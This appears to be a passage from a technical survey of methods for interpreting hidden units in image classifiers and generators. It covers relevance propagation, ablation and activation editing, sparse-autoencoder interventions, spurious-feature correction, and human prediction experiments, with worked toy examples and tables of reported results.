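| 7 and 94 | Round buttons and dials | Positive | Negative |
| 357 | Keyboard keys | Negative | Positive |
| 446 | Both round and angular buttons | None or slightly negative | None or slightly negative |

The network used the differences between the four channels to tell the two classes apart. Someone who compared only activations might have labelled all four "button" and merged them as duplicates. Channel 446 was highly relevant for a third class, "typewriter keyboard".

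### Does relevance find the units that matter?

These cases are persuasive, but the researchers selected them. A more systematic test is to switch off the most relevant channels and see whether the output score falls further than it does with another ranking. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) ran this test on four networks that locate objects in pictures. For 100 predictions per network, they ranked the channels of a layer, set them to zero from the top down, and measured how far the score fell. They repeated this in several layers and averaged the results. Higher numbers in the table mean a larger fall. The networks' scores are on different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

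| Ranking by | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, epsilon rule | 4.32 | 3.24 | 2.39 | 1.45 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 4.90 | 2.78 | 2.02 | 1.34 |
| LRP, z-plus rule | 4.57 | 2.52 | 1.85 | 1.20 |
| Gradient | 4.81 | 3.66 | 1.81 | 1.09 |
| Highest activation | 3.03 | 2.10 | 1.46 | 0.83 |

Every LRP rule did clearly better than activation. Part of the reason is that activation ignores which object is being explained. When a picture contained several giraffes, a channel for spotted skin was active on all of them, but its relevance map covered only the giraffe being explained. Relevance was also concentrated in fewer channels. In YOLOv6, 18–23% of the channels accounted for 80% of the relevance, depending on the rule, while 80% of the activation was spread over 44–49% of the channels.

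The advantage over the plain gradient is smaller, and in DeepLabV3+ the gradient outperformed every LRP rule. No single rule performed best in all four networks.

Dreyer and colleagues also used relevance to look for objects that a network recognises partly by their surroundings. In YOLOv6, channels that responded to dogs were relevant to detecting frisbees. Switching those channels off lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in pictures with a dog and had no significant effect in pictures without one. In one photograph, painting over the dog made the network miss the frisbee.

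### Sets of units in several layers

CRP is a procedure for passing relevance back through chosen units. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, instead start by defining the relevance of any set of units in any layers. Their basic element is a walk, a path through the network with one unit from each layer. The relevance of a walk is the output's share of the total, multiplied by the fraction LRP passes on at each step back. The relevances of all walks add up to 1.

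The small network has four walks, which correspond to the four inner cells of the first table. Dividing these by the output of 5 gives 0.8 and 0.4 through $h_1$, and −0.4 and 0.2 through $h_2$. The relevance of a set of units is the sum over all walks that pass through it:

- LRP gives the joint relevance of an input and the output. For $x_1$, this is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.
- RelMax ranks examples by the joint relevance of a hidden unit and the output, which is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 for $h_1$.
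- CRP gives the joint relevance of an input, a hidden unit and the output. For $x_1$ and $h_1$, this is 0.8.

Relevances follow the same arithmetic as probabilities, except that they can be negative. For example, the conditional relevance of $x_1$ given $h_1$ is 0.8/1.2, or two thirds, which is the fraction of its relevance that $h_1$ passed to $x_1$. Given $h_2$, it is −0.4/−0.2 = 2, whereas a probability cannot exceed 1.

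Keeping the total relevance at 1 makes units in different layers comparable. Xiong and colleagues demonstrated this with a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, so early inputs pass through more layers than late ones. They trained it on sequences of 100 steps in which only step 80 determined the answer. The normalised measure gave step 80 the most relevance, while a version in which the total grew at every step back gave huge relevances to the earliest steps.

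The researchers checked their measure against interventions. If $f$ is the output and $f_{-A}$ is the output with $A$ set to zero, the joint contribution of $A$ and $B$ is

$C = f - f_{-A} - f_{-B} + f_{-A,B}$

In the small network, the output is 5. It falls to 2 without $x_1$, to −1 without $h_1$ and to 0 without both. The joint contribution of $x_1$ and $h_1$ is therefore 5 − 2 + 1 + 0 = 4, which equals the relevance from CRP. The output is 6 without $h_2$ and 2 without both $x_1$ and $h_2$, so their joint contribution is 5 − 2 − 6 + 2 = −1, whereas the relevance was −2. The two differ because without $x_1$ the total in $h_2$ would be −1, which the unit replaces with zero. Relevance propagation can't account for this because it uses only the activations from the original input.

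The next table shows the correlation between the joint contributions and four estimates of them. The small network has two hidden layers and classifies handwritten digits. "Summed LRP" adds up the separate relevances of the units in a set, "removal" is the drop in the output when the whole set is switched off, and "activation" adds up the units' activations. The clusters are groups of image positions with similar activations.

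| Estimate | Digits, pairs of hidden units | Digits, pairs plus a pixel | VGG-16, pairs of channels | VGG-16, pairs of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised relevance | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Summed LRP | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.33 |
| Removal | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Activation | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.16 |

The normalised measure performs best in every comparison, but the baselines are weak. Summed LRP gives a high score to two units that are each very relevant, even if they have no path in common. CRP with a mask in both layers would have been a stronger baseline, because it calculates the same quantity up to scale. The results are more useful as a measure of how well relevance predicts the effect of an intervention. Relevance predicts the joint contribution of two hidden units very well in the digit classifier, but in VGG-16 the correlation is 0.53, so relevance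 accounts for a little more than a quarter of the variation.

For a photograph of whales, the most relevant pair of channels in two late layers of VGG-16 focused on the fins, and for a photograph of a bird, it focused on the head. Xiong and colleagues point out that picking the most relevant channel in one layer and then the most relevant channel feeding it can miss the most relevant pair.

### How much depends on the rule

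Different rules gave different answers for the small network, and all of them conserved the output, so choosing between rules requires another criterion. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) look for one by treating LRP as an optimisation problem. They describe relevance as a flow from the output to the inputs, in which every hidden unit sends on as much as it receives. Many flows satisfy this condition, so they take a reference from the network's forward calculation and look for the flow whose proportions at each unit are closest to it in KL divergence.

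Gibaru and Nyiri prove that each reference has a single best flow, which matches the reference's proportions exactly. If the reference consists of all contributions, positive and negative, the best flow is the basic rule. If it consists of only the positive contributions, the best flow is z-plus. This gives the rules a common mathematical basis but doesn't determine which to use, because each rule is optimal for its own reference. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't identify which reference to choose or guarantee that the result is faithful to the network.

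They therefore compared the rules experimentally on VGG-16. To measure faithfulness, they divided each of 200 photographs into patches and blurred the patches one by one, once from most to least relevant and once from least to most. A good map makes the class score fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so faithfulness is measured as the area between the two curves. The last column compares the maps for the two highest-scoring classes in each of 50 photographs, where 1 means that both maps rank the pixels in the same order.

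| Rule | Score absorbed by biases | Negative share of the map | Faithfulness | Similarity of maps for two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 92% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Z-plus | 16% | 0% | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Weighted | 32% | 20% | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Sinkhorn | 9% | 0% | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Random map | – | – | 0.00 | – |

The weighted rule gives positive contributions a weight of 2 and negative ones a weight of −1. The new Sinkhorn rule matches the amounts flowing along all connections at once, whereas the other rules match proportions unit by unit. It took 22 seconds per image, compared with 0.16 seconds for z-plus, and was less faithful.

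The basic rule did barely better than a random map. Its values alternate between positive and negative from one pixel to the next and largely cancel within a patch. It was also the least stable rule. Noise too weak to see changed its maps by 1.5%, compared with about 0.1% or less for z-plus and the weighted rule. The jump in the small network when $h_2$ switched off shows how this instability can arise.

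This result seems to conflict with Dreyer and colleagues' finding that the epsilon rule, a close relative of the basic rule, was among the best. But Dreyer and colleagues ranked channels, while Gibaru and Nyiri ranked patches of pixels. Relevance becomes noisier the further back it is propagated, and summing it over a whole channel removes some of the noise. The studies also used different networks. A rule that makes poor heat maps may therefore still be a good choice for hidden units.

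The ranking changed on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network whose hidden activations can be negative. The basic rule's faithfulness rose to 0.22. Z-plus lost 45% of the output score because some units received only negative contributions and so had nothing to pass relevance to. A repaired version of z-plus kept the whole score and also reached a faithfulness of 0.22. The best result, 0.25, came from a variant that counts positive contributions more heavily in more active units. Anyone who uses relevance on a new kind of network should therefore test the rules on it.

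### Maps that ignore the class

The last column of the table shows a more serious problem. Under every rule except the basic one, the maps for the predicted class and the runner-up ranked the pixels in almost the same order. A map that hardly depends on the class can't explain why the network chose one class over the other.

In 2019, *When Explanations Lie* showed mathematically why the z-plus rule produces nearly the same pattern of relevance at the input whatever relevances enter at the top. Each step back through the network multiplies the list of relevances by that layer's matrix of fractions, none of which is negative under z-plus. As more of these matrices are multiplied together, the product approaches a rank-1 matrix, whose columns are all multiples of one another, so changing the relevances at the top changes little except the overall scale at the input.

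In a network with two units per layer, each unit might pass 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts in the first unit, the split is (0.6, 0.4) after one layer, (0.52, 0.48) after two and (0.504, 0.496) after three. Starting with all of it in the second unit gives the same numbers in reverse order, so after three layers the result barely depends on where the relevance started. Negative fractions can prevent this, and the basic rule avoids it because it is equivalent to multiplying the input by the gradient.

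For hidden units, the problem should be less severe in late layers, because relevance has passed through fewer tables by then. Achtibat and colleagues also used z-plus only for convolutional layers and the epsilon rule for the fully connected layers above them. The four button channels were in the last convolutional layer, so their relevances were calculated with the epsilon rule alone. This is why the relevances could be negative and why they changed with the class. The heat maps of individual channels are more vulnerable to the problem, because they depend on z-plus all the way down to the pixels.

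An experiment by Gibaru and Nyiri gives some reassurance about these maps. They ran CRP in reverse, calculating which channels carried the relevance of a chosen image region. They used 200 photographs of cats and dogs in which people had marked the animal and its head. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, under z-plus, half of the head's relevance typically passed through 24 of the 512 channels. The ten channels that carried the most head relevance drew 76% of their relevance from the head, which covered 21% of the image. Only three of these ten were also among the top ten for the body.

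The channels' maps therefore aren't all the same. But a convolutional unit receives input only from a limited area of the image, so maps of channels that are active in different places will differ even if the rule blurs everything within each area. The experiment shows that the maps are informative about which parts of the image a channel responds to, but much less so about which details it uses there. Gibaru and Nyiri also note that their figures describe the flow of relevance and do not test the channels causally.

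### Attention, and networks built to add up

The rules above divide a sum among its terms. Transformers also multiply activations by one another, because their attention layers average across patches using weights calculated from the image itself. If a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, there is no obvious way to divide the credit for the product, 2, between the weight and the value.

One solution is to send all the relevance to the value and none to the weight, as Xiong and colleagues describe for a similar gate in recurrent networks. This conserves the total relevance but doesn't explain why the network attended where it did. If the network recognised a dog by attending to its ears, the explanation would include the ears but not whatever made the network attend to them. In 2024, Achtibat and other researchers published AttnLRP, an extension of LRP for attention layers.

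A different approach is to build the network so that its contributions add up without a separate rule. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, combined two components to do this, in both convolutional networks and vision transformers. The first is the B-cos layer, which has no biases. Each unit multiplies its inputs $x$ by weights $\hat{w}$ of total length 1, and then scales the result down if the inputs and weights point in different directions:

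$a = (\hat{w} \cdot x)\,\lvert \cos(\hat{w}, x) \rvert^{B-1}$

Here $B$ is a constant that controls how strict the scaling is. For any given input, the second factor is a fixed number, so the unit's output is a weighted sum of its inputs. The same is then true of a stack of such layers.

The second component is a sparse autoencoder in the middle of the network. The later layers receive only its reconstruction, whereas autoencoders are usually used to analyse a layer without changing the network's computation. Every class score is therefore exactly the sum of the contributions from the autoencoder's entries. In one example, an early entry for the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the score for "school bus". Adding the autoencoder reduced ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 percentage points.

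All classes share the same entries, so any two can be compared directly. One network mistook a photograph of basketball for volleyball. The entries that contributed to both scores matched balls, jerseys, people in shirts and limbs, which explains why the network confused the two sports. One other entry contributed only to volleyball and another only to basketball.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues removed entries in order of their contribution and compared the damage with that from rankings based on gradients and on random changes. The scores and the accuracy fell fastest with the contribution ranking. In an early layer, accuracy collapsed after they removed only a few entries. These entries contributed to every decision, so it seems an entry can be necessary without helping to distinguish one class from another.

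Even when the inputs' contributions add up exactly to a unit's output, an input's contribution can differ from the change in output when that input is removed. Suppose a B-cos unit has $B$ = 2, weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and inputs of 3 and 4. The inputs point in the same direction as the weights, so the scaling factor is 1 and the output is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. Setting the second input to 0 reduces the weighted sum to 1.8 and the scaling factor to 0.6, which gives an output of 1.08. Removing the second input therefore lowers the output by 3.92, although its contribution was 3.2.

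FaCT also explains only networks built in this way. It can't show what an existing VGG-16 has learned.

### From a relevance to a name

Relevance propagation assigns each hidden unit a number but doesn't identify the concept the unit represents. In the small network, the relevances of 6 and −1 show that $h_1$ raised the output and $h_2$ lowered it, but not that $h_1$ adds its inputs and $h_2$ subtracts them. The rows (4, 2) and (−2, 1) also show that $x_2$ lowers $h_2$, but someone still has to look at several inputs and recognise the pattern. In CRP, that person looks at the RelMax examples, and the resulting names have the same weaknesses as names based on any other top examples.

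CRP also treats each channel as one concept, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues object that this assumption need not hold. Achtibat and colleagues themselves expect that groups of channels often encode a concept together. RelMax can separate the uses of a polysemantic channel only if they belong to different classes. FaCT in effect masks the entries of a sparse autoencoder instead, which avoids relying on single channels but makes the explanation depend on the choice of dictionary.

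Despite these problems, people who saw CRP explanations were better at detecting that a classifier relied on an irrelevant border than people who saw only heat maps, although they rated their explanations as less clear. Achtibat and colleagues also applied CRP to time series, and concluded that examples can convey what a hidden unit responds to as long as the data can be visualised. Relevance propagation would work the same way in a network that predicts travel choices, but the RelMax examples would be rows of travel times, costs and personal details.

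## Switching units off and changing them

Relevance propagation estimates a unit's contribution from a single run of the network. An intervention instead changes the unit's activation and runs the later layers again. If the result is different, the output depended on the unit. Recorded activations alone can't establish this dependence, as the idle unit C in the first section showed.

### Choosing a replacement value

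Ablation doesn't literally remove a unit, since the next layer still receives a number from it. The effect depends on which number the researcher chooses. In the toy network from the first section, unit A had an activation of 1.2 and unit B had 0.4. Suppose that A averages 0.5 over all images and is 0.2 on some other image:

| Value given to A | Score for "left" | Score for "above" | Probability of "left" |
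|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (unchanged) | 2.0 | −0.4 | 0.92 |
| 0 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 (the mean) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 (from the other image) | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.35 |

Zero is a normal value for a unit that is inactive on most images. But if a unit's activation always lies between 5 and 6, the later layers never received a zero from it during training, so some of the damage from setting it to zero may come from the unfamiliar value.

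Setting a unit to its mean can be just as unnatural as setting it to zero. A unit that is at 10 on one image in ten and at 0 on the rest has a mean of 1, a value it never takes. This may be why Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that setting units to their means damaged a classifier of small photographs more than setting them to zero did.

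Replacing a unit's value with its value from another image keeps that unit's value natural, but the new value may not fit with those of the other units. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for single units. Suppose the activations of two units for one class fill a disc of radius 1. Measured from the centre, one image lies at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). Taking the first unit's value from the first image and the second unit's value from the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Enough swaps will produce a point outside any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

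Pushing activations outside their normal range is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate units that are otherwise silent. Grant and colleagues give an example with four activations. Class A consists of (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B of (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). A later unit computes $\max(0,\, h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$, which is 0 in all four cases. To turn B into A, a researcher might add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B case becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the silent unit's output rises to 0.5. In their network this unit alone then produces the answer "A", so the intervention succeeds through a mechanism that the network never uses on real inputs.

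### Removing units from a scene classifier

In the ski resort experiment described earlier, Bau and colleagues set units in the last convolutional layer to zero without retraining the network. They used training images to rank the layer's 512 units and other images to measure the effect of zeroing units together, which guards against a ranking that fits the training images by chance.

| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 classes |
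|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first column and 0.27% in the second. Twenty units were therefore nearly enough to recognise ski resorts, although the other classes needed the remaining units. The pattern held across all 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Units that were important for many classes also matched labelled concepts better than units important for one class or none.

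### Selective units that seem not to matter

Two years earlier, Morcos and colleagues had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They measured how selective each unit was for a class:

$\text{selectivity} = \dfrac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on bedrooms and 2 elsewhere has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. They then set units to zero one at a time and recorded how much the network's overall error grew.

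A unit's selectivity hardly predicted how much damage removing it would do. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between the two was 0.095. In a classifier of small photographs it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, though the early layers accounted for most of this effect. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others. The researchers warned that studying highly selective units, or synthesising images for them, might be misleading.

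Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that much of the disagreement comes from averaging over classes. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, they removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes, a 23-point drop on one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. A unit's selectivity predicted the size of its largest single-class drop but, as Morcos and colleagues had found, did not predict large drops in overall accuracy.

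*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that selectivity was only weakly related to a unit's importance, even when importance was measured by the largest single-class loss. The correlation was statistically significant, with a magnitude of about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

Redundancy could explain why some units seem unimportant. Suppose two units both respond to snow, and the next layer detects snow if either is active. Removing either one changes nothing, so testing them separately would suggest that neither matters, but removing both disables the detector. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues that fits this explanation. In that study, removing single units confirmed the result of Morcos and colleagues, but removing many units together suggested that selectivity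 was beneficial.

The evidence for a class may also be spread over several units. When Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, always choosing the one whose removal hurt a given class most, the class lost about 28 points after five units and more than 40 after ten. Removing random units had a negligible effect. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design and found that the five that did best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. A network that works well may therefore depend less on any single unit.

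Finally, the two sides tested different properties. A bed unit is selective for a feature that several classes share, so its class selectivity can be modest. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features. Their result is good evidence against judging a unit's importance by its class selectivity, but it does not settle the importance of units that match concepts such as beds.

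### Switching objects on and off in generated images

Researchers can see the effect of switching off an image generator's units in the pictures it produces, whereas a classifier gives them only a changed score. Bau and colleagues studied a generator trained to imitate photographs of churches. They found the units whose activity best overlapped with trees in the images and set the top 20 to zero. Over 10,000 images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and the generator filled in walls and windows where trees had hidden them.

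They also forced 20 door units to high values at chosen positions. Doors appeared on buildings, most easily where there was already a window, but almost never in the sky or on a tree. The effect of these units therefore depends on the rest of the scene.

Switching off units did not remove every kind of object. In *GAN Dissection* (2018), switching off 20 of 512 units erased most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms, but only shrank the tables and chairs. The paper suggests that chairs help define a conference room for the generator. Another possible reason is redundancy, as other units may produce the same object. In a generator of kitchens, Bau and colleagues found a unit that was usually more active when there was a large window, but windows often appeared without it.

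### From an effect to a name

An ablation shows that the output depends on a unit, but not that the unit's name is right. If removing a "snow" unit makes the network worse at recognising ski resorts, we would expect the same loss if the unit actually detected large white areas. To decide between the names, researchers have to find images that fit only one of them, such as a white wall or snow in deep shade, and check both the unit's activation and the effect of removing it. The watermark channel in the previous section also detected whiskers, which shows that a name that fits one class can fail for another.

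Switching off units in the generator gives better evidence for naming them, because trees disappear and buildings do not. But the researchers chose the units by their overlap with trees, and a unit for foliage in general might pass the same test.

An ablation that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because another unit may perform the same function. When an ablation has an effect, comparing it with ablations of randomly chosen units helps to show whether the damage is specific to the concept.

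### Editing directions and dictionary entries

If a concept is spread over several units, the same experiment can be done on a concept direction $v$ of length 1. The edit gives the layer's activations $h$ a chosen value $t$ along that direction and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged:

$h' = h + (t - v \cdot h)\,v$

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) proposes removing a concept by setting $t$ to its average over image patches without the concept, or to a low value from the range found in real images. Either choice keeps $t$ realistic, but its combination with the other values may not be.

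Editing along a direction that only detects a concept can give bad results. In the two-unit layer from the section on concept directions, a cat is (1, 0) and a boat is (0, 1), but the best cat detector has weights in the ratio 0.3 to −0.7. Setting a cat's value along the detector's direction to zero gives (0.85, 0.36), which leaves most of the cat and adds some boat.

*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes an edit that replaces one concept with another. The edit removes the part of the activations along concept A and adds the same amount along concept B. If the model then answers B, this counts as evidence that the directions affect its behaviour. In the two-unit layer, replacing "cat" with "boat" turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), as intended. But a car, stored as (0.7, 0.7), becomes (0, 1.4), a stronger boat signal than any real boat produces. An edit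 can therefore work on the images it was designed for and still change unrelated concepts stored in the same units.

Sparse autoencoders allow the same kind of edit on dictionary entries. However, they rebuild a layer imperfectly, so replacing the activations with a reconstruction can change the prediction even when no concept is removed. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) controls for this in an aircraft classifier. The researchers set one entry to zero, either at the position where it was most active or at all 49 positions, and compared the result with an unedited reconstruction and with the removal of a random entry. An effect can be credited to the chosen entry only if it is larger than the effects of both controls.

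Some edits test many entries at once. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports that setting the most active entries to zero sharply reduced a vision transformer's accuracy. This shows that the entries carry information the model needs, but removing so much of the activation at once is weak evidence about any single concept.

*Concept-SAE* (2025) edits the scores for named concepts, such as "beard", in a model that classifies faces as male or female. Raising the scores of relevant concepts corrected cases where men were misclassified as women, and lowering them corrected the opposite errors. The paper concludes that ambiguous concept scores caused these errors. This is plausible, but a large enough change towards "male" could also correct a mistake that had some other cause.

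Control over entries is good but not exact. *From Activation to Intervention* (November 2026) edits entries for individual patches of an image to change an entry for the whole image. Steering usually moved the target entry in the intended direction, but two measures of agreement reached only 87.0% and 73.9% with the more reliable method.

An apparent lack of effect can result from a programming error. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which uses toy networks with known features, one entry pointed in the opposite direction to its feature. The first version of the code pushed it the wrong way, and the output layer replaced the resulting negative values with zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0.

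Training an edit to produce a desired answer increases the risk that it will work through pathways that are normally inactive. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added pathways to four language models that were inactive on every test prompt but could become active when an intervention pushed later layers outside their usual range. They then trained a search for the direction whose replacement would switch the model between "he" and "she". When the pathways were visible as unusual activity in individual units, 81–100% of the search's successes relied mainly on them. Measuring the distance between the edited activations and the nearest natural ones did not identify these cases, and performed worse than chance on this task.

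Unmodified models gave more reassuring results. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of successes depended on unusual activity when the search had to avoid the most likely directions. Liu and Chen could not reliably detect pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual. They did not test vision models, so the size of the problem in those models is unknown.

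### Removing reliance on spurious features

One use of these edits is to stop a classifier from relying on a spurious feature, one that accompanies a class in the training data but is not a valid reason for the prediction. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) sets entries to zero if they are more active on average when the spurious feature is present. The researchers had to choose how large this difference must be, balancing gains for the worst-performing group of images against losses for the others.

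In April 2026, Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five corrections under difficult conditions. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on five data sets, four of them in two versions:

- artificial images of bright or dark squares, with the brightness of the background as the spurious feature
- smiling and unsmiling faces, with the opacity of a watermark
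- blond and non-blond people, with gender
- tissue with and without cancer, with the colour cast of the hospital's images
- ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, with their size

Except in the follicle data, there were 800 training images, with only eight in each group that broke the spurious pattern. The table gives accuracy averaged equally over the four combinations of class and spurious feature, then over the nine versions. Every method except CFKD received correct labels for the spurious feature.

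| Method | What it changes | Average accuracy | Versions improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 64.7% | – |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | 68.8% | 8 of 9 |
| Group DRO | Retrains the network with more weight on groups with large errors | 71.3% | 9 of 9 |
| P-ClArC | Fixes the value along the feature's direction for every image, then retrains | 75.2% | 9 of 9 |
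| RR-ClArC | Retrains with a penalty on sensitivity to that direction | 78.9% | 8 of 9 |
| CFKD | Adds altered images that expose the network's mistakes, then retrains | 84.1% | 8 of 9 |

P-ClArC is the edit in the formula above, with $t$ taken from images without the spurious feature. It helped in every version, which is good evidence that the directions it edited affected the predictions. But the models often still relied heavily on the spurious feature. On one version of the smiling data, P-ClArC raised accuracy for the worst group only from 1.0% to 14.3%, compared with 84.4% for CFKD.

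CFKD's lead needs some qualification, partly because Bender helped to develop the method. CFKD also relies on a teacher to recognise when an altered image still belongs to its original class. In this study the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, but in practice it would have to be a human expert. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images that the classifier had mostly already learned to label correctly. CFKD's one failure was on a version of the cancer data, where it brought no improvement. Delzer and Bender could not find out why.

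The other four methods need labels showing which images contain the spurious feature. The researchers therefore repeated the tests with labels from SpRAy, which groups images by how similar their relevance patterns are. SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine versions, and the researchers usually had to outline the groups by hand. In one small group, only 20% of the labels were right. P-ClArC and Group DRO still improved all five versions, but RR-ClArC reduced accuracy on the follicles from 72.5% to 68.8%.

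Choosing where to edit was difficult even with correct labels. On one version of the hair colour data, P-ClArC worked best on the test images when applied at layer 6, but on the validation images it worked best at layer 1. Each of the rare groups had only two validation images, too few to show reliably which edit had worked.

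## Experiments with people

Researchers ask people to predict how a hidden unit will respond to new images, to measure how much synthetic images and top examples help them understand the unit.

### Predicting a unit's response

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed the basic experiment. Each trial is about one channel:

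1. The participant sees nine reference images that activate the channel strongly and nine that activate it least.
2. Two new photographs appear between them. One is among those that activate the channel most, and the other is among those that activate it least.
3. The participant picks the photograph that should activate the channel strongly, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.
4. The screen shows the right answer.

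Lay participants did not need to know what a channel is. They were told only that a computer program had favourite images, and had to say which of two photographs would be another favourite. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

Asking people whether an explanation looks clear is simpler than testing their predictions, but they have no way to notice if a clear explanation is wrong. Borowski and colleagues asked participants how intuitive they found some of the synthetic images. The ratings varied widely between participants and averaged out to neutral, although images of the same kind helped the same participants make correct predictions.

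A fair test also needs a comparison group without the explanation, because the test images alone may give the answer away. Barez and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation as the difference between the two:

$\text{utility} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$

### Photographs against synthetic images

In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks made predictions for 45 channels of GoogLeNet. They were right 92% of the time with photographs as references, 82% with synthetic images and close to 50% with no references. With photographs, they were also more confident and answered 3.7 seconds faster on correct trials. The researchers had included the photographs only as a simple baseline, and the result surprised them.

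A second experiment had 23 participants, ten of them experts, and covered 80 channels. With the full set of references, accuracy was 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. With a single strongly activating image, it was 73% and 64% respectively. Experts did no better than lay people. It also didn't matter much whether the channels were chosen at random or picked because their synthetic images looked easy to interpret, which suggests that the attractive examples in publications are not unusually informative.

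One objection is that photographs make better references because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how units behave on natural images. That is reasonable, but their task could not test whether synthetic images help people distinguish what activates a unit from what often appears with it. A participant who thinks a wheel channel responds to roads will usually still choose correctly, because most of the photographs contain both.

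The same group therefore designed a harder task. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took photographs that strongly activate a channel and made two copies of each, covering part of each copy with a plain square. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activates the channel more. For example, someone who knows that a channel responds to wheels should pick the copy in which the wheel is still visible.

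Of 323 crowd workers, 250 passed the quality checks, 50 for each type of reference image. Each completed 18 main trials. The paper's two first authors also did the task as experts, with every type of reference image.

| Reference images | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 62% |
| Synthetic images | 67–68% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Photographs and synthetic images | 67% | 68% |
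| Photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |

Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than the other references did. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is least covered, without using any references, gets 63% right. Lack of effort or knowledge can't explain the low scores, since the people who designed the task did only slightly better.

Part of the difficulty comes from the task itself. The square has a fixed size and may cover some road along with the wheel. Accuracy also tended to be lower when the two copies activated the channel by similar amounts. Even so, synthetic images had no advantage, which they should have had if they isolated causes as well as their supporters believe. Both studies used the 2017 method from *Feature Visualization*, so the result may not hold for newer methods such as MACO.

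### Larger and newer networks

Units in larger networks could be easier to interpret, since these networks have more room to give each concept its own unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this with the basic two-photograph task in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks, and 76,000 of these passed their checks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million ImageNet photographs and others from 400 million images with captions.

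With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks had units that were easier to interpret than GoogLeNet's, and the units of ConvNeXt and the vision transformer were harder to interpret. Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did in every network where the researchers compared the two.

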